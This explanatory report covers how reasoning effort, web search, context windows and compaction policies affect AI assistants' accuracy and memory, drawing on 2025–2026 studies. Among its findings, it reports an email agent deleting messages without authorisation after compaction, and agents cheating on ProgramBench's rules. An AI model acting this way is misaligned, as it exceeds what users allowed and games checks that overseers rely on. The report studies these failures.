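The small dips mean little, because each cell comes from only 30 problems. But the difference between 7 and 22 for Qwen3-8B is large. With 20,000 tokens, it could solve at least 15 problems that it failed without thinking, so the setting caused those failures. It failed another eight even at its best budget. DeepSeek-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, never solved more than 16 at any budget. Each model's best score depended on its weights, and the budget determined how close it came to that score.

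Better weights can also reduce how much a model loses at low effort. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort settings often beats its earlier models at xhigh. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A task that needed high effort last year may need only low effort now, so a company that tested its settings on an old model should test them again.

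### When more reasoning does not help

Iacobacci and colleagues also found that how a product uses its reasoning tokens can matter as much as how many it uses. They compared one long attempt of 24,000 tokens with a method they call Summary, in which the model makes three separate attempts and then merges them into one answer, using 6,000 tokens for each of the four steps. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B solved 20 in one long attempt and 24 with Summary. On the 2025 problems, it solved 18 and 22, respectively. DeepSeek-8B did no better with Summary at that token budget in either year.

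In another test, Qwen3-8B also did better when it checked its answer without further reasoning and tried again if it judged the answer wrong. With 4,000 tokens per attempt, this raised its score on the problems from 2024 from 14 to 20. With a single attempt of 8,000 tokens, the most that two attempts could use, it solved 17. Three problems is a small difference on a test of this size. Still, a long chain of reasoning can carry an early mistake to the end, and a fresh attempt gives the model a chance to avoid it.

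The same experiments give only weak evidence that long reasoning does harm. DeepSeek-8B solved 16 problems at 10,000 tokens and 12 at 24,000, a drop that could be due to chance. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished also differs from choosing a higher effort level, where the model can still stop when it is done.

Better evidence that longer reasoning can do harm comes from tasks designed to provoke it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant details. One might mention an apple and an orange, add a probability that the apple is of a certain variety, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude models became more distracted by these details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better, but were more likely to treat a question as a famous problem that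 it only resembled. When the task was to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely less on hours of study, a sensible clue, and more on less useful ones. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this.

Few real questions are built as traps, so these results don't mean that high effort is usually worse. But real messages contain irrelevant details, and Anthropic's *migration guide* warns that the max effort setting can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks. Google lists fact retrieval and classification among the tasks that don't need thinking.

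Questions of judgement may also gain little from more reasoning. Kraishan used 30 short management decisions to test models for six common biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version with the bias added, and Kraishan measured how far a model's answer moved between the two, as a share of the answer scale. GPT-5.1's answers moved by an average of 24% of the scale without reasoning and 30% with it. The increase could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. None of the four reasoning models became reliably less biased as it reasoned more.

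That test covers only a small part of the range that products offer. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 reasoning tokens on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 600 at most, so the test can't rule out a benefit from tens of thousands. Kraishan did find that an instruction to restate every number in the question before answering seemed to reduce anchoring, and it needed no extra reasoning. Anchoring fell on all five questions that tested for it, but five questions are too few to exclude chance (p = 0.057).

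## Whether more reasoning reduces invented facts

Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, such as a birthday missing from its training text. It can help the model solve a puzzle, because a puzzle usually contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question usually doesn't contain its answer.

Reasoning can still change the answer. It may help the model recall a stored fact that it can't produce straight away, or catch a mistake in its first attempt. It may also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

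Reasoning improves the same model's accuracy much less on factual questions than on mathematics. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Thinking raised its average score from 39.0% to 79.2% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and from 25.7% to 27.6% on six sets of factual questions.

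### Recalling a stored fact and checking a draft

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning lets models answer some simple factual questions they otherwise almost never get right, even though these questions have no steps to work through. They give two explanations. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens are. The model may also write down related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve, as someone trying to remember an actor's name might list their films. But when the model invented one of these related facts, its final answer was also more likely to be a hallucination.

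*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve directly. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly. It led to correct answers for only about 5–15% of the facts they hadn't stored, and some of those answers were presumably good guesses.

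Suppose an assistant with thinking off misses 100 questions, 60 about facts stored in its weights and 40 about facts that aren't. If turning thinking on corrects half of the first group and a tenth of the second, it fixes 30 and 4 errors, and a tester would be right to blame the setting for those 34. Of the remaining 66 errors, 30 concern stored facts the model still can't recall, and 36 concern facts it would need to get from another source.

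Models don't always use their reasoning well for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step helped them recall facts, though they don't need that instruction for mathematics or code. Further training also improved their recall.

Reasoning can help a model check a draft in much the same way. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in factual passages and asked models to find them. One passage linked Samsung's television service to the webOS operating system. With thinking on, the model caught the error by recalling that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen. On average, thinking helped five Qwen3 models find and correct such errors. This kind of check works only if the model has stored the fact that exposes the mistake.

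### Right answers that thinking overturns

Even when thinking raises average accuracy only slightly, it can make many wrong answers right and many right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without thinking on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives each result as a share of all questions.

| Qwen3 model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Net gain |
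|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 points |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 points |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 points |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.70 points |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 points |

For every three answers that thinking corrected in the 8B model, it made about two correct answers wrong. On another dataset, NQ_Open, the model's gains (9.42%) and losses (8.12%) nearly cancelled out.

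In one case, a model asked which country administers Christmas Island correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues call this failure thinking-induced hallucination. The reasoning in such cases often contained phrases like "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused".

The table probably overstates how often thinking replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Some answers would change at random between two runs at the same setting. The graders also counted "I don't know" as wrong, so some of the lost answers may be abstentions. But randomness is unlikely to explain all the losses. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B a larger set of questions six times in each mode, it answered some of them correctly at least five times without thinking and at most once with thinking.

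It is hard to tell in advance which questions thinking will harm, and so when to switch it off. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when Qwen3-8B should think. With the classifier, the model averaged 26.6% on the six factual sets, lower than the 27.6% it got by thinking every time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of eight models working as agents. Higher effort often raised overall success, but the models failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort, and they couldn't yet choose the right effort from a task description.

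Wang and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3-8B further, comparing its answers after thinking with its direct answers to the same questions. This discouraged reasoning that made answers worse and raised the average to 29.6%. Thinking-induced hallucination is therefore partly a result of training, even though changing a setting can trigger it.

### Long answers with citations

Most of these tests ask for a single fact, whereas people often want several paragraphs with sources. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such answers with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except on the coding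 questions.

An automated judge picks out individual claims, searches the web for the cited sources and reads their full text where needed. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support what the model wrote. For example, one model cited a real paper about SimpleQA but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For coding, the judge checks for nonexistent packages and functions and marks the whole reply as hallucinated if it finds one.

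To limit costs, Fan and colleagues checked 100 conversations in each subject other than coding, and at most five claims per reply. They compared effort levels on the legal questions, without web search:

| Model and effort | Hallucinated claims | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
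| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 made far fewer unsupported claims with reasoning than without, even though it made more claims in total at low effort than at none. High effort improved on low by only another three points, and medium did worse than both. The medium result may not mean much, because errors within one conversation tend to occur together. The follow-up questions also depend on the model's earlier answers, so the three settings didn't face exactly the same questions.

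The table has no row for Opus at "none", so Opus may only look like the opposite case. Between low and high effort, both models changed little compared with GPT-5.2's drop of 17.6 points from "none" to low. This is consistent with a large benefit from a little reasoning and a small one from adding more, but the results can't show whether Opus got the large benefit.

Opus's rate held steady, but its number of errors rose. At high effort, it cited 46% more sources than at low effort and gave the judge more claims to check. Multiplying the rates by the number of claims checked gives about 547 hallucinated claims at low effort and 651 at high effort. Supported claims also rose, from about 637 to 803. The true increases were probably larger, because the judge checked at most five claims per reply.

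A longer answer can be more useful and also more likely to contain a mistake. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 59% chance of being entirely right, and one with ten claims has a 35% chance. A lawyer looking for leads might prefer the longer answer, but someone who copies all of it into a court filing would be safer with the shorter one.

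The benefit for GPT-5.2 was also smaller outside law. Raising effort from none to medium lowered its rate from 79.4% to 75.3% on research questions and from 36.8% to 32.2% on coding, but the rate on medical guidelines rose from 72.7% to 74.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2's average across the four subjects was 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it. Changing the model made a larger difference for Claude. On the legal questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 67.1%, compared with 44.8% for Opus 4.5 at the same effort level.

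These rates are high partly because the judge was strict. A claim failed if the citation gave the wrong year or page, or if the source supported only part of the description, so a rate of 46% doesn't mean that almost half of GPT-5.2's statements about the law were false. The judge agreed with human graders on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was real, and on 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two human graders agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support.

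Hallucination rates generally rose from the first turn to the third in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 later repeated 20% of its incorrect first-turn references with thinking off, and 12.5% with medium effort. Opus repeated only 4%, so repeated references can't account for much of its rise. In coding, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations began with broad requests to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention.

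### Obscure things and things that don't exist

Fan and colleagues also tested whether models admit ignorance, using 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. One asked for the dimensions of a real artwork from a local gallery, and another asked which gallery represents an artwork that doesn't exist.

The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items than on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess more on obscure items because these appear somewhere in the training text, so a guess might be right, and training rewards guessing. As in the earlier abstention tests, the effect of reasoning varied by model. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's model tended to abstain less with thinking.

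Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a much larger test from 62,411 invented names. They combined parts of real ones to get names like "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", then discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Any reply that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination. They compared effort levels on one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. These are its hallucination rates for invented terms:

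| Question | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| Where was it discovered? | 72.7% | 43.9% |

With more reasoning, the model invented facts less often on every kind of question. For made-up events, places and creative works, the average over the same four kinds of question fell from 50.7% to 41.8%. But at medium effort the model often reached its token limit before giving an answer, and Jung and Gonen excluded those cases. If the model tended to run out of tokens on the hardest names, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

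The wording of the question mattered more than reasoning effort. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-20B almost never affirmed that an invented term existed when asked directly. When the question assumed the term existed and asked where someone had discovered it, the model accepted the premise 44% of the time. So a user who isn't sure something is real is better off asking about that before asking for details.

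Qiu and colleagues found a different effect on passages describing invented things. The models could judge each passage hallucinated or sound, or answer "uncertain". With thinking on, the Qwen3 models answered "uncertain" less often and scored higher. Since "uncertain" earned half a point and every passage was about something invented, the thinking must have produced more right verdicts than wrong ones. But judging someone else's text is a different task from answering a question, so the result doesn't show that thinking makes models invent less.

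### Questions whose answers are in the text

In *HalluWorld*, the benchmark of small simulated worlds, the prompt describes what the model needs to know, so missing knowledge is not a problem. The benchmark counts any answer that contradicts the simulated world as a hallucination. HalluHard uses a narrower definition, which would classify an arithmetic slip as a reasoning error rather than a hallucination. *HalluWorld* therefore partly measures the kind of problem solving that benefits from reasoning effort.

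This is clearest in its chess questions, such as whether a piece has a defender or how many pieces the players have captured. GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of them wrong with reasoning off and 0.3% at medium effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 39.7% to 19.8%.

Results differed between the other two kinds of world. One consists of rooms on a grid, with doors, keys, fires and floods. The other consists of long records of commands an AI agent typed into a Linux computer, with questions about what happened to the files. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

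| Effort | Sonnet 4.6, grid | Sonnet 4.6, grid (causal) | Sonnet 4.6, Linux | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, Linux |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.2% | 19.7% | 20.8% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| Low | 8.1% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Medium | 7.7% | 24.0% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| High | 8.0% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Max or xhigh | 8.1% | 27.1% | 13.8% | – | 4.7% |

Effort hardly changed the overall grid results, but Sonnet got worse as effort increased at the causal questions, which ask what will happen next, such as which floor tiles a flood will have covered a few steps later. *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to invent a plausible but false intermediate step. This would resemble the Christmas Island case, but it remains a hypothesis. GPT-5.5's rate on the causal questions stayed at about 25% at every effort level, so Sonnet's decline doesn't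 extend to every model.

On the Linux records, more reasoning effort helped both models, and most of GPT-5.5's gain came with the first level. The benchmark may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of switching reasoning on, because it limited models without reasoning to 256-token answers, which left them little room to work anything out.

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 got 27 of the 529 Linux questions wrong. About 23 of those errors were on the roughly 100 questions that test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence, and on these it did slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. Reasoning removed nearly all the errors in reading and tracking the record, but the model still sometimes claimed more than the record supported.

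Most of these results can be explained by where the answer is found. Reasoning helps most when the answer follows from text in the prompt, as in chess. It helps less, and sometimes does harm, when the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights. When the answer is in neither place, the model can at best abstain, and whether reasoning makes that more likely varies by model. Sonnet's results on causal questions are an exception, because the prompt contained the rules and more reasoning still made the answers worse.

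For newer models, the published comparisons mostly cover the highest effort settings, where the differences are tiny. On AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at max effort and 67% at xhigh, according to the tester's *All evaluations*. Artificial Analysis earlier gave GPT-6 Astra 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh on the test's main score, which deducts points for wrong answers. These figures suggest that raising effort from one high setting to the next adds little knowledge, but they don't show how many more facts the same models would invent at low effort.

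### Web search compared with effort

Web search, another setting the product layer controls, can supply facts that aren't in the model's weights. On HalluHard, search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Opus ran at high effort and GPT-5.2 at medium, both with and without search.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
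|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The largest gains came on research and medical questions, where the models were worst at recalling details from memory. In law, going from no reasoning to high effort lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 20.7 points, while search at medium effort raised it by 2.1 points. Opus also did slightly worse on coding with search. A company choosing between paying for more reasoning and paying for search would therefore need to know what its users ask about.

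HalluHard is also a favourable test for search, because it grades citations against web pages, which search can find. But Qiu and colleagues reached a similar result on a different task, where search generally helped the Qwen3 models find planted errors more than thinking did, though weaker models had trouble using what it returned. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial assistants decline to answer questions about invented names, probably because it finds no matches. They warn that a search for a rare but real term may return a few results, and the model might still invent the rest.

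Search also changes the kind of error that remains. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains much of the gap in unsupported claims. A user who follows a GPT-5.2 link will therefore usually find a real paper, but about half the time it won't fully support the claim.

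## What the assistant keeps of the conversation: dropped reasoning, truncation and summaries

Web search can supply facts that aren't in the model's weights, but it can't recover something the user said an hour ago. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend any information it needs. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness has to leave some of it out.

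### What each memory policy loses

The simplest policy is to resend the whole conversation with every message. Apart from cost and context rot, this works until the context window is full. The product must then either refuse the next message or discard part of the history.

Truncation removes the oldest part of the conversation. It takes little compute and keeps recent turns word for word. But people often begin with the most important things, such as the document, the goal and the conditions every answer has to meet, so the typical error is an answer that breaks one of those conditions. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, may also repeat a failed attempt because the record of the failure has been removed.

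A compaction summary can cover the whole conversation, but it loses wording and detail. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes programming agents that have to rediscover what they had just learned because the summary condensed their latest findings too heavily. A summary can also be wrong about earlier work, and the model then has no original to check it against.

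If the harness drops the model's earlier reasoning, the remaining text might show that the model recommended the second of three suppliers but not how it compared them. If the model needs the comparison again, it would have to repeat it and could reach a different result. If the user asks why it chose that supplier, it can only infer a plausible reason from that text, and this may not be the original one.

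A product can also store notes outside the conversation, in a file or database, and return them to the model's context later. These notes can outlast any context window, but they help only if they are accurate and the harness or the model retrieves them at the right moment. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that rely on outdated, fabricated or mixed-up memories without checking them.

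### An allergy stated on turn 1

Suppose a user begins a chat with "I'm allergic to peanuts. Help me plan next week's dinners." The harness has room for 20,000 tokens of conversation and each turn takes about 1,000, so the space is full after turn 20. On turn 21, the user asks for a sauce to go with Thursday's noodles.

| Policy | What remains of turn 1 | Likely reply on turn 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Nothing | A satay sauce made with peanut butter |
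| Good summary | "Planning seven dinners. Allergic to peanuts." | A ginger and soy sauce, with a reminder to check labels |
| Poor summary | "Planning seven dinners. Likes Thai food." | A satay sauce made with peanut butter |

The satay reply is wrong but confident, because satay is an ordinary answer to the question and nothing in the text suggests that a condition is missing. A worse summary might add that the menu already takes the user's dietary needs into account. The assistant could then tell the user that the satay is safe for them.

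The outcome might be different if the user asked directly, "What am I allergic to?" *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, condensed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly, said that the other 12 were gone and invented nothing. Each question named the fact it needed, so Claude could notice when that fact was missing, whereas the question about noodles doesn't mention allergies. Twelve missing facts are too few to show that invention is rare.

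Truncation may also do no harm if the condition comes up again. If the assistant wrote on turn 12 that it was leaving out peanuts because of the allergy, that sentence is still in the window on turn 21.

### How often summaries drop a user's conditions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested "side constraints", their term for instructions that, much like the allergy, limit how the model may pursue a goal without changing the goal. In one experiment, an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails to delete but was told "don't act until I tell you to." Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the harness condensed it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

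Over 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction and deleted emails in 30 afterwards. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 in which the summary dropped it (37%). All 100 sessions included compaction and a message to continue, so those alone can't explain the difference. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

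When the testers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. Repeating an instruction helps, but the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it was in its context. The misleading summaries were also still in the context, so it would be wrong to attribute all 13 failures to the model's weights.

In larger tests, Wang and colleagues placed constraints in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns, a form of truncation, preserved almost none of the constraints from the first message. In the tool-using sessions, summaries kept up to about 90% of the constraints when there were 10,000 tokens to condense. That share fell as the text grew to 100,000 tokens, because the summaries stayed roughly the same length and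 had to leave out more.

Users can make a summary a little more likely to keep a constraint by labelling it as important. When the testers put "This is an important constraint:" before the instruction, one summariser kept 22.0% of the constraints in the tool-using sessions instead of 9.1%, and another kept 38.3% instead of 24.4%. Constraints near the end of the text also survived more often.

The 17% average probably overstates the loss in an ordinary chat. Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, and Wang and colleagues made each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first of these as no longer relevant. However, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks.

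Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much smaller losses in real work. They examined 44 sessions in which people used Claude Code, and the next summary kept about 81% of the 269 constraints users had given. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An allergy is most like the instructions about what to leave alone.

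That 81% is for a single round of compaction, and losses build up because each new summary starts from the previous one. If every round kept 81%, about 53% of the constraints would survive three rounds. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that after three rounds, retention was 62.0% for general knowledge from a conversation and 31.5% for facts about particular events.

Salle and colleagues saw the same build-up on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program. The task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

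The model writing the summary made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. All three used the same harness and prompt, so the loss can't be due to the product layer alone. Some of the gap may come from how often each model had to condense its work. Losing the rules can't explain why agents began to cheat on this test, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

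### Why scores can hide the loss

An agent can lose a third of its rules and still get the same score. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning research, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether Salle and colleagues condensed the history when it reached 160,000 tokens or 380,000. The agents could reread work they had saved in files, and the task never changed. A chat about dinners has no such files, and the user may add conditions at any time.

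Some models and settings did worse. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when the harness waited until at least 260,000 tokens to condense the history, but 0.38 when it condensed at 160,000. Having the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6. A company that uses a cheaper model for summaries may therefore make a strong model look weaker, and a test on one model won't show whether the same policy would hurt another. These scores come from only two runs on each of three papers, so small differences mean little.

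### OpenAI's test with ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of memory policies because a player has to learn from its own past moves. It consists of 135 unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each control does, work out the goal and carry what it has learned from one level to the next. Humans can solve all of the games. A model scores lower if it needs more actions than the human baseline.

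In July 2026, OpenAI tested how much the harness contributed to the poor score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on these games. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind those moves. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares this setup with the settings the company uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant.

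| | Official harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept |
| When the history is too long | Oldest text deleted | History condensed |
| Limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
| Score on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Output tokens | About six times as many | One-sixth as many |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times as high with the same weights. It also wrote far less, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. A large amount of reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee good work, since the model may be repeating reasoning that the harness has discarded. The different units for the limit probably matter little here, because most of the text is game grids, which OpenAI says its models read at about one token per character.

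The published scores don't show how much each setting contributed, because both settings differ between them. OpenAI says it turned on retained reasoning first, and the model then thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It says adding compaction brought a further improvement, but it gives no score for retained reasoning alone. OpenAI also had an interest in finding a large gap, because it tested its own model and used the result to recommend its own developer interface.

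ARC Prize didn't dispute the approach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to every developer and not designed for the test. Chollet warned of "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize later ran its own comparison on GPT-6 Astra and found a gap in the same direction. The Decoder compares the 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%, a nearly fivefold difference, but the 7.8% doesn't come from the public games.

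Salle and colleagues tested the effect of losing reasoning alone by removing the earlier reasoning just before each summary, a milder change than discarding it after every action. GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. These results suggest that some models depend on their old reasoning much more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol may also depend heavily on it, since OpenAI trained it with its reasoning kept in the history.

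Even with the better harness, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Better memory can't correct a wrong idea and may preserve it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 cleared a forgiving first level in 37 actions despite its mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The model built on that theory in the next level, which required matching and pushing shapes, and never recovered.

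The same analysis found that GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but kept drifting to others, comparing one game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong in turn. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model. Given OpenAI's result, the official harness may have caused some of the drifting.

### Notes kept outside the conversation

A short list of the user's constraints can prevent much of the loss. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraint, such as "allergic to peanuts" in the dinner planner example, into a separate list, which the harness then attached to each summary. The list contained more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings. When models had to choose between two answers, one of which broke a constraint, they chose the permitted one 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it.

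Saving the full history seems to help less. Salle and colleagues wrote it to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, this didn't raise the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents recover any lost constraints. But an agent has to decide to open the file, and the dinner planner would have no reason to search its old messages for an allergy it can't see.

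Notes can also introduce errors. If the user mentions on turn 8 that a guest can't eat eggs, the system might record that the user can't eat them, and a later update might delete the peanut allergy as out of date. *HaluMem* (2025) tests memory systems for false or missing entries when they extract notes, update them and use them to answer questions. It finds that mistakes accumulate and grow from one stage to the next. Most research on summaries measures what they omit, so there is less evidence on how often they contain invented details.

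### Context windows by subscription plan

A subscriber's context window depends on their plan and the model they choose. The Claude figures below are from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The Gemini figures are from Google and date from when the Gemini app offered Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ChatGPT figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* (mid-2026), where "Thinking" means that the user has manually selected the reasoning model.

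| Plan | Context window, in tokens |
|---|---:|
| Claude, paid plans, newest models | 1,000,000 |
| Claude, paid plans, older models | 200,000 to 1,000,000 |
| ChatGPT Free, Instant | 16,000 |
| ChatGPT Plus, Instant | 32,000 |
| ChatGPT Plus, Thinking | 256,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, Instant | 128,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, Thinking | 400,000 |
| Gemini without a plan | 32,000 |
| Gemini, Google AI Plus | 128,000 |
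| Gemini, Google AI Pro and Ultra | 1,000,000 |

The ChatGPT figures are uncertain. OpenAI's pricing page from the same period gave the free plan 27,000 tokens instead of 16,000. AI Toolbox, a company that sells add-ons for ChatGPT, read OpenAI's plan table in September and reported 54,000 tokens for Plus in Instant mode in *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*. OpenAI's current guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, doesn't list a context window for any plan, so subscribers can't learn from it how much of a long chat the model can see.

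Users can fill only part of the context window with their own text. A free user's window was 27,000 tokens, but OpenAI estimated that the user could enter about 12 pages, because standing instructions, stored memories, reasoning and the reply share the same space. At Google's rate of 1,500 pages per million tokens, 12 pages are about 8,000 tokens, less than a third of that window. For Plus users on ChatGPT's Thinking setting, half of the 256,000-token window was for output.

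An app's window can also be much smaller than the one developers get for the same model. AI Toolbox reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 1.05 million tokens from developers but only 256,000 in ChatGPT on the Plus plan. A long document that fits in a developer's test may therefore not fit in the app.

### Whether users are told

Users can easily miss when the model loses part of a chat, because the app still shows the whole conversation. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude summarises earlier messages as the chat nears the limit. Anthropic says that people may occasionally notice Claude "organizing its thoughts", but this doesn't show them what the summary left out. Anthropic also keeps the full chat so that Claude can refer back to it. A single message that is too long does produce a clear error, which Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages* quotes as "Your message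 will exceed the length limit for this chat."

Google warns on its Gemini help page that answers may not take all the content into account once the content exceeds the context window. The app notifies people when they are close to their usage limit, but the help page mentions no such notice for the context window.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT condenses conversations that grow too long, but AI Toolbox says that ChatGPT usually drops the earliest messages without warning and only sometimes announces that a conversation has reached its maximum length. AI Toolbox offers no test to support its account, and it has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a product that includes a context window meter.

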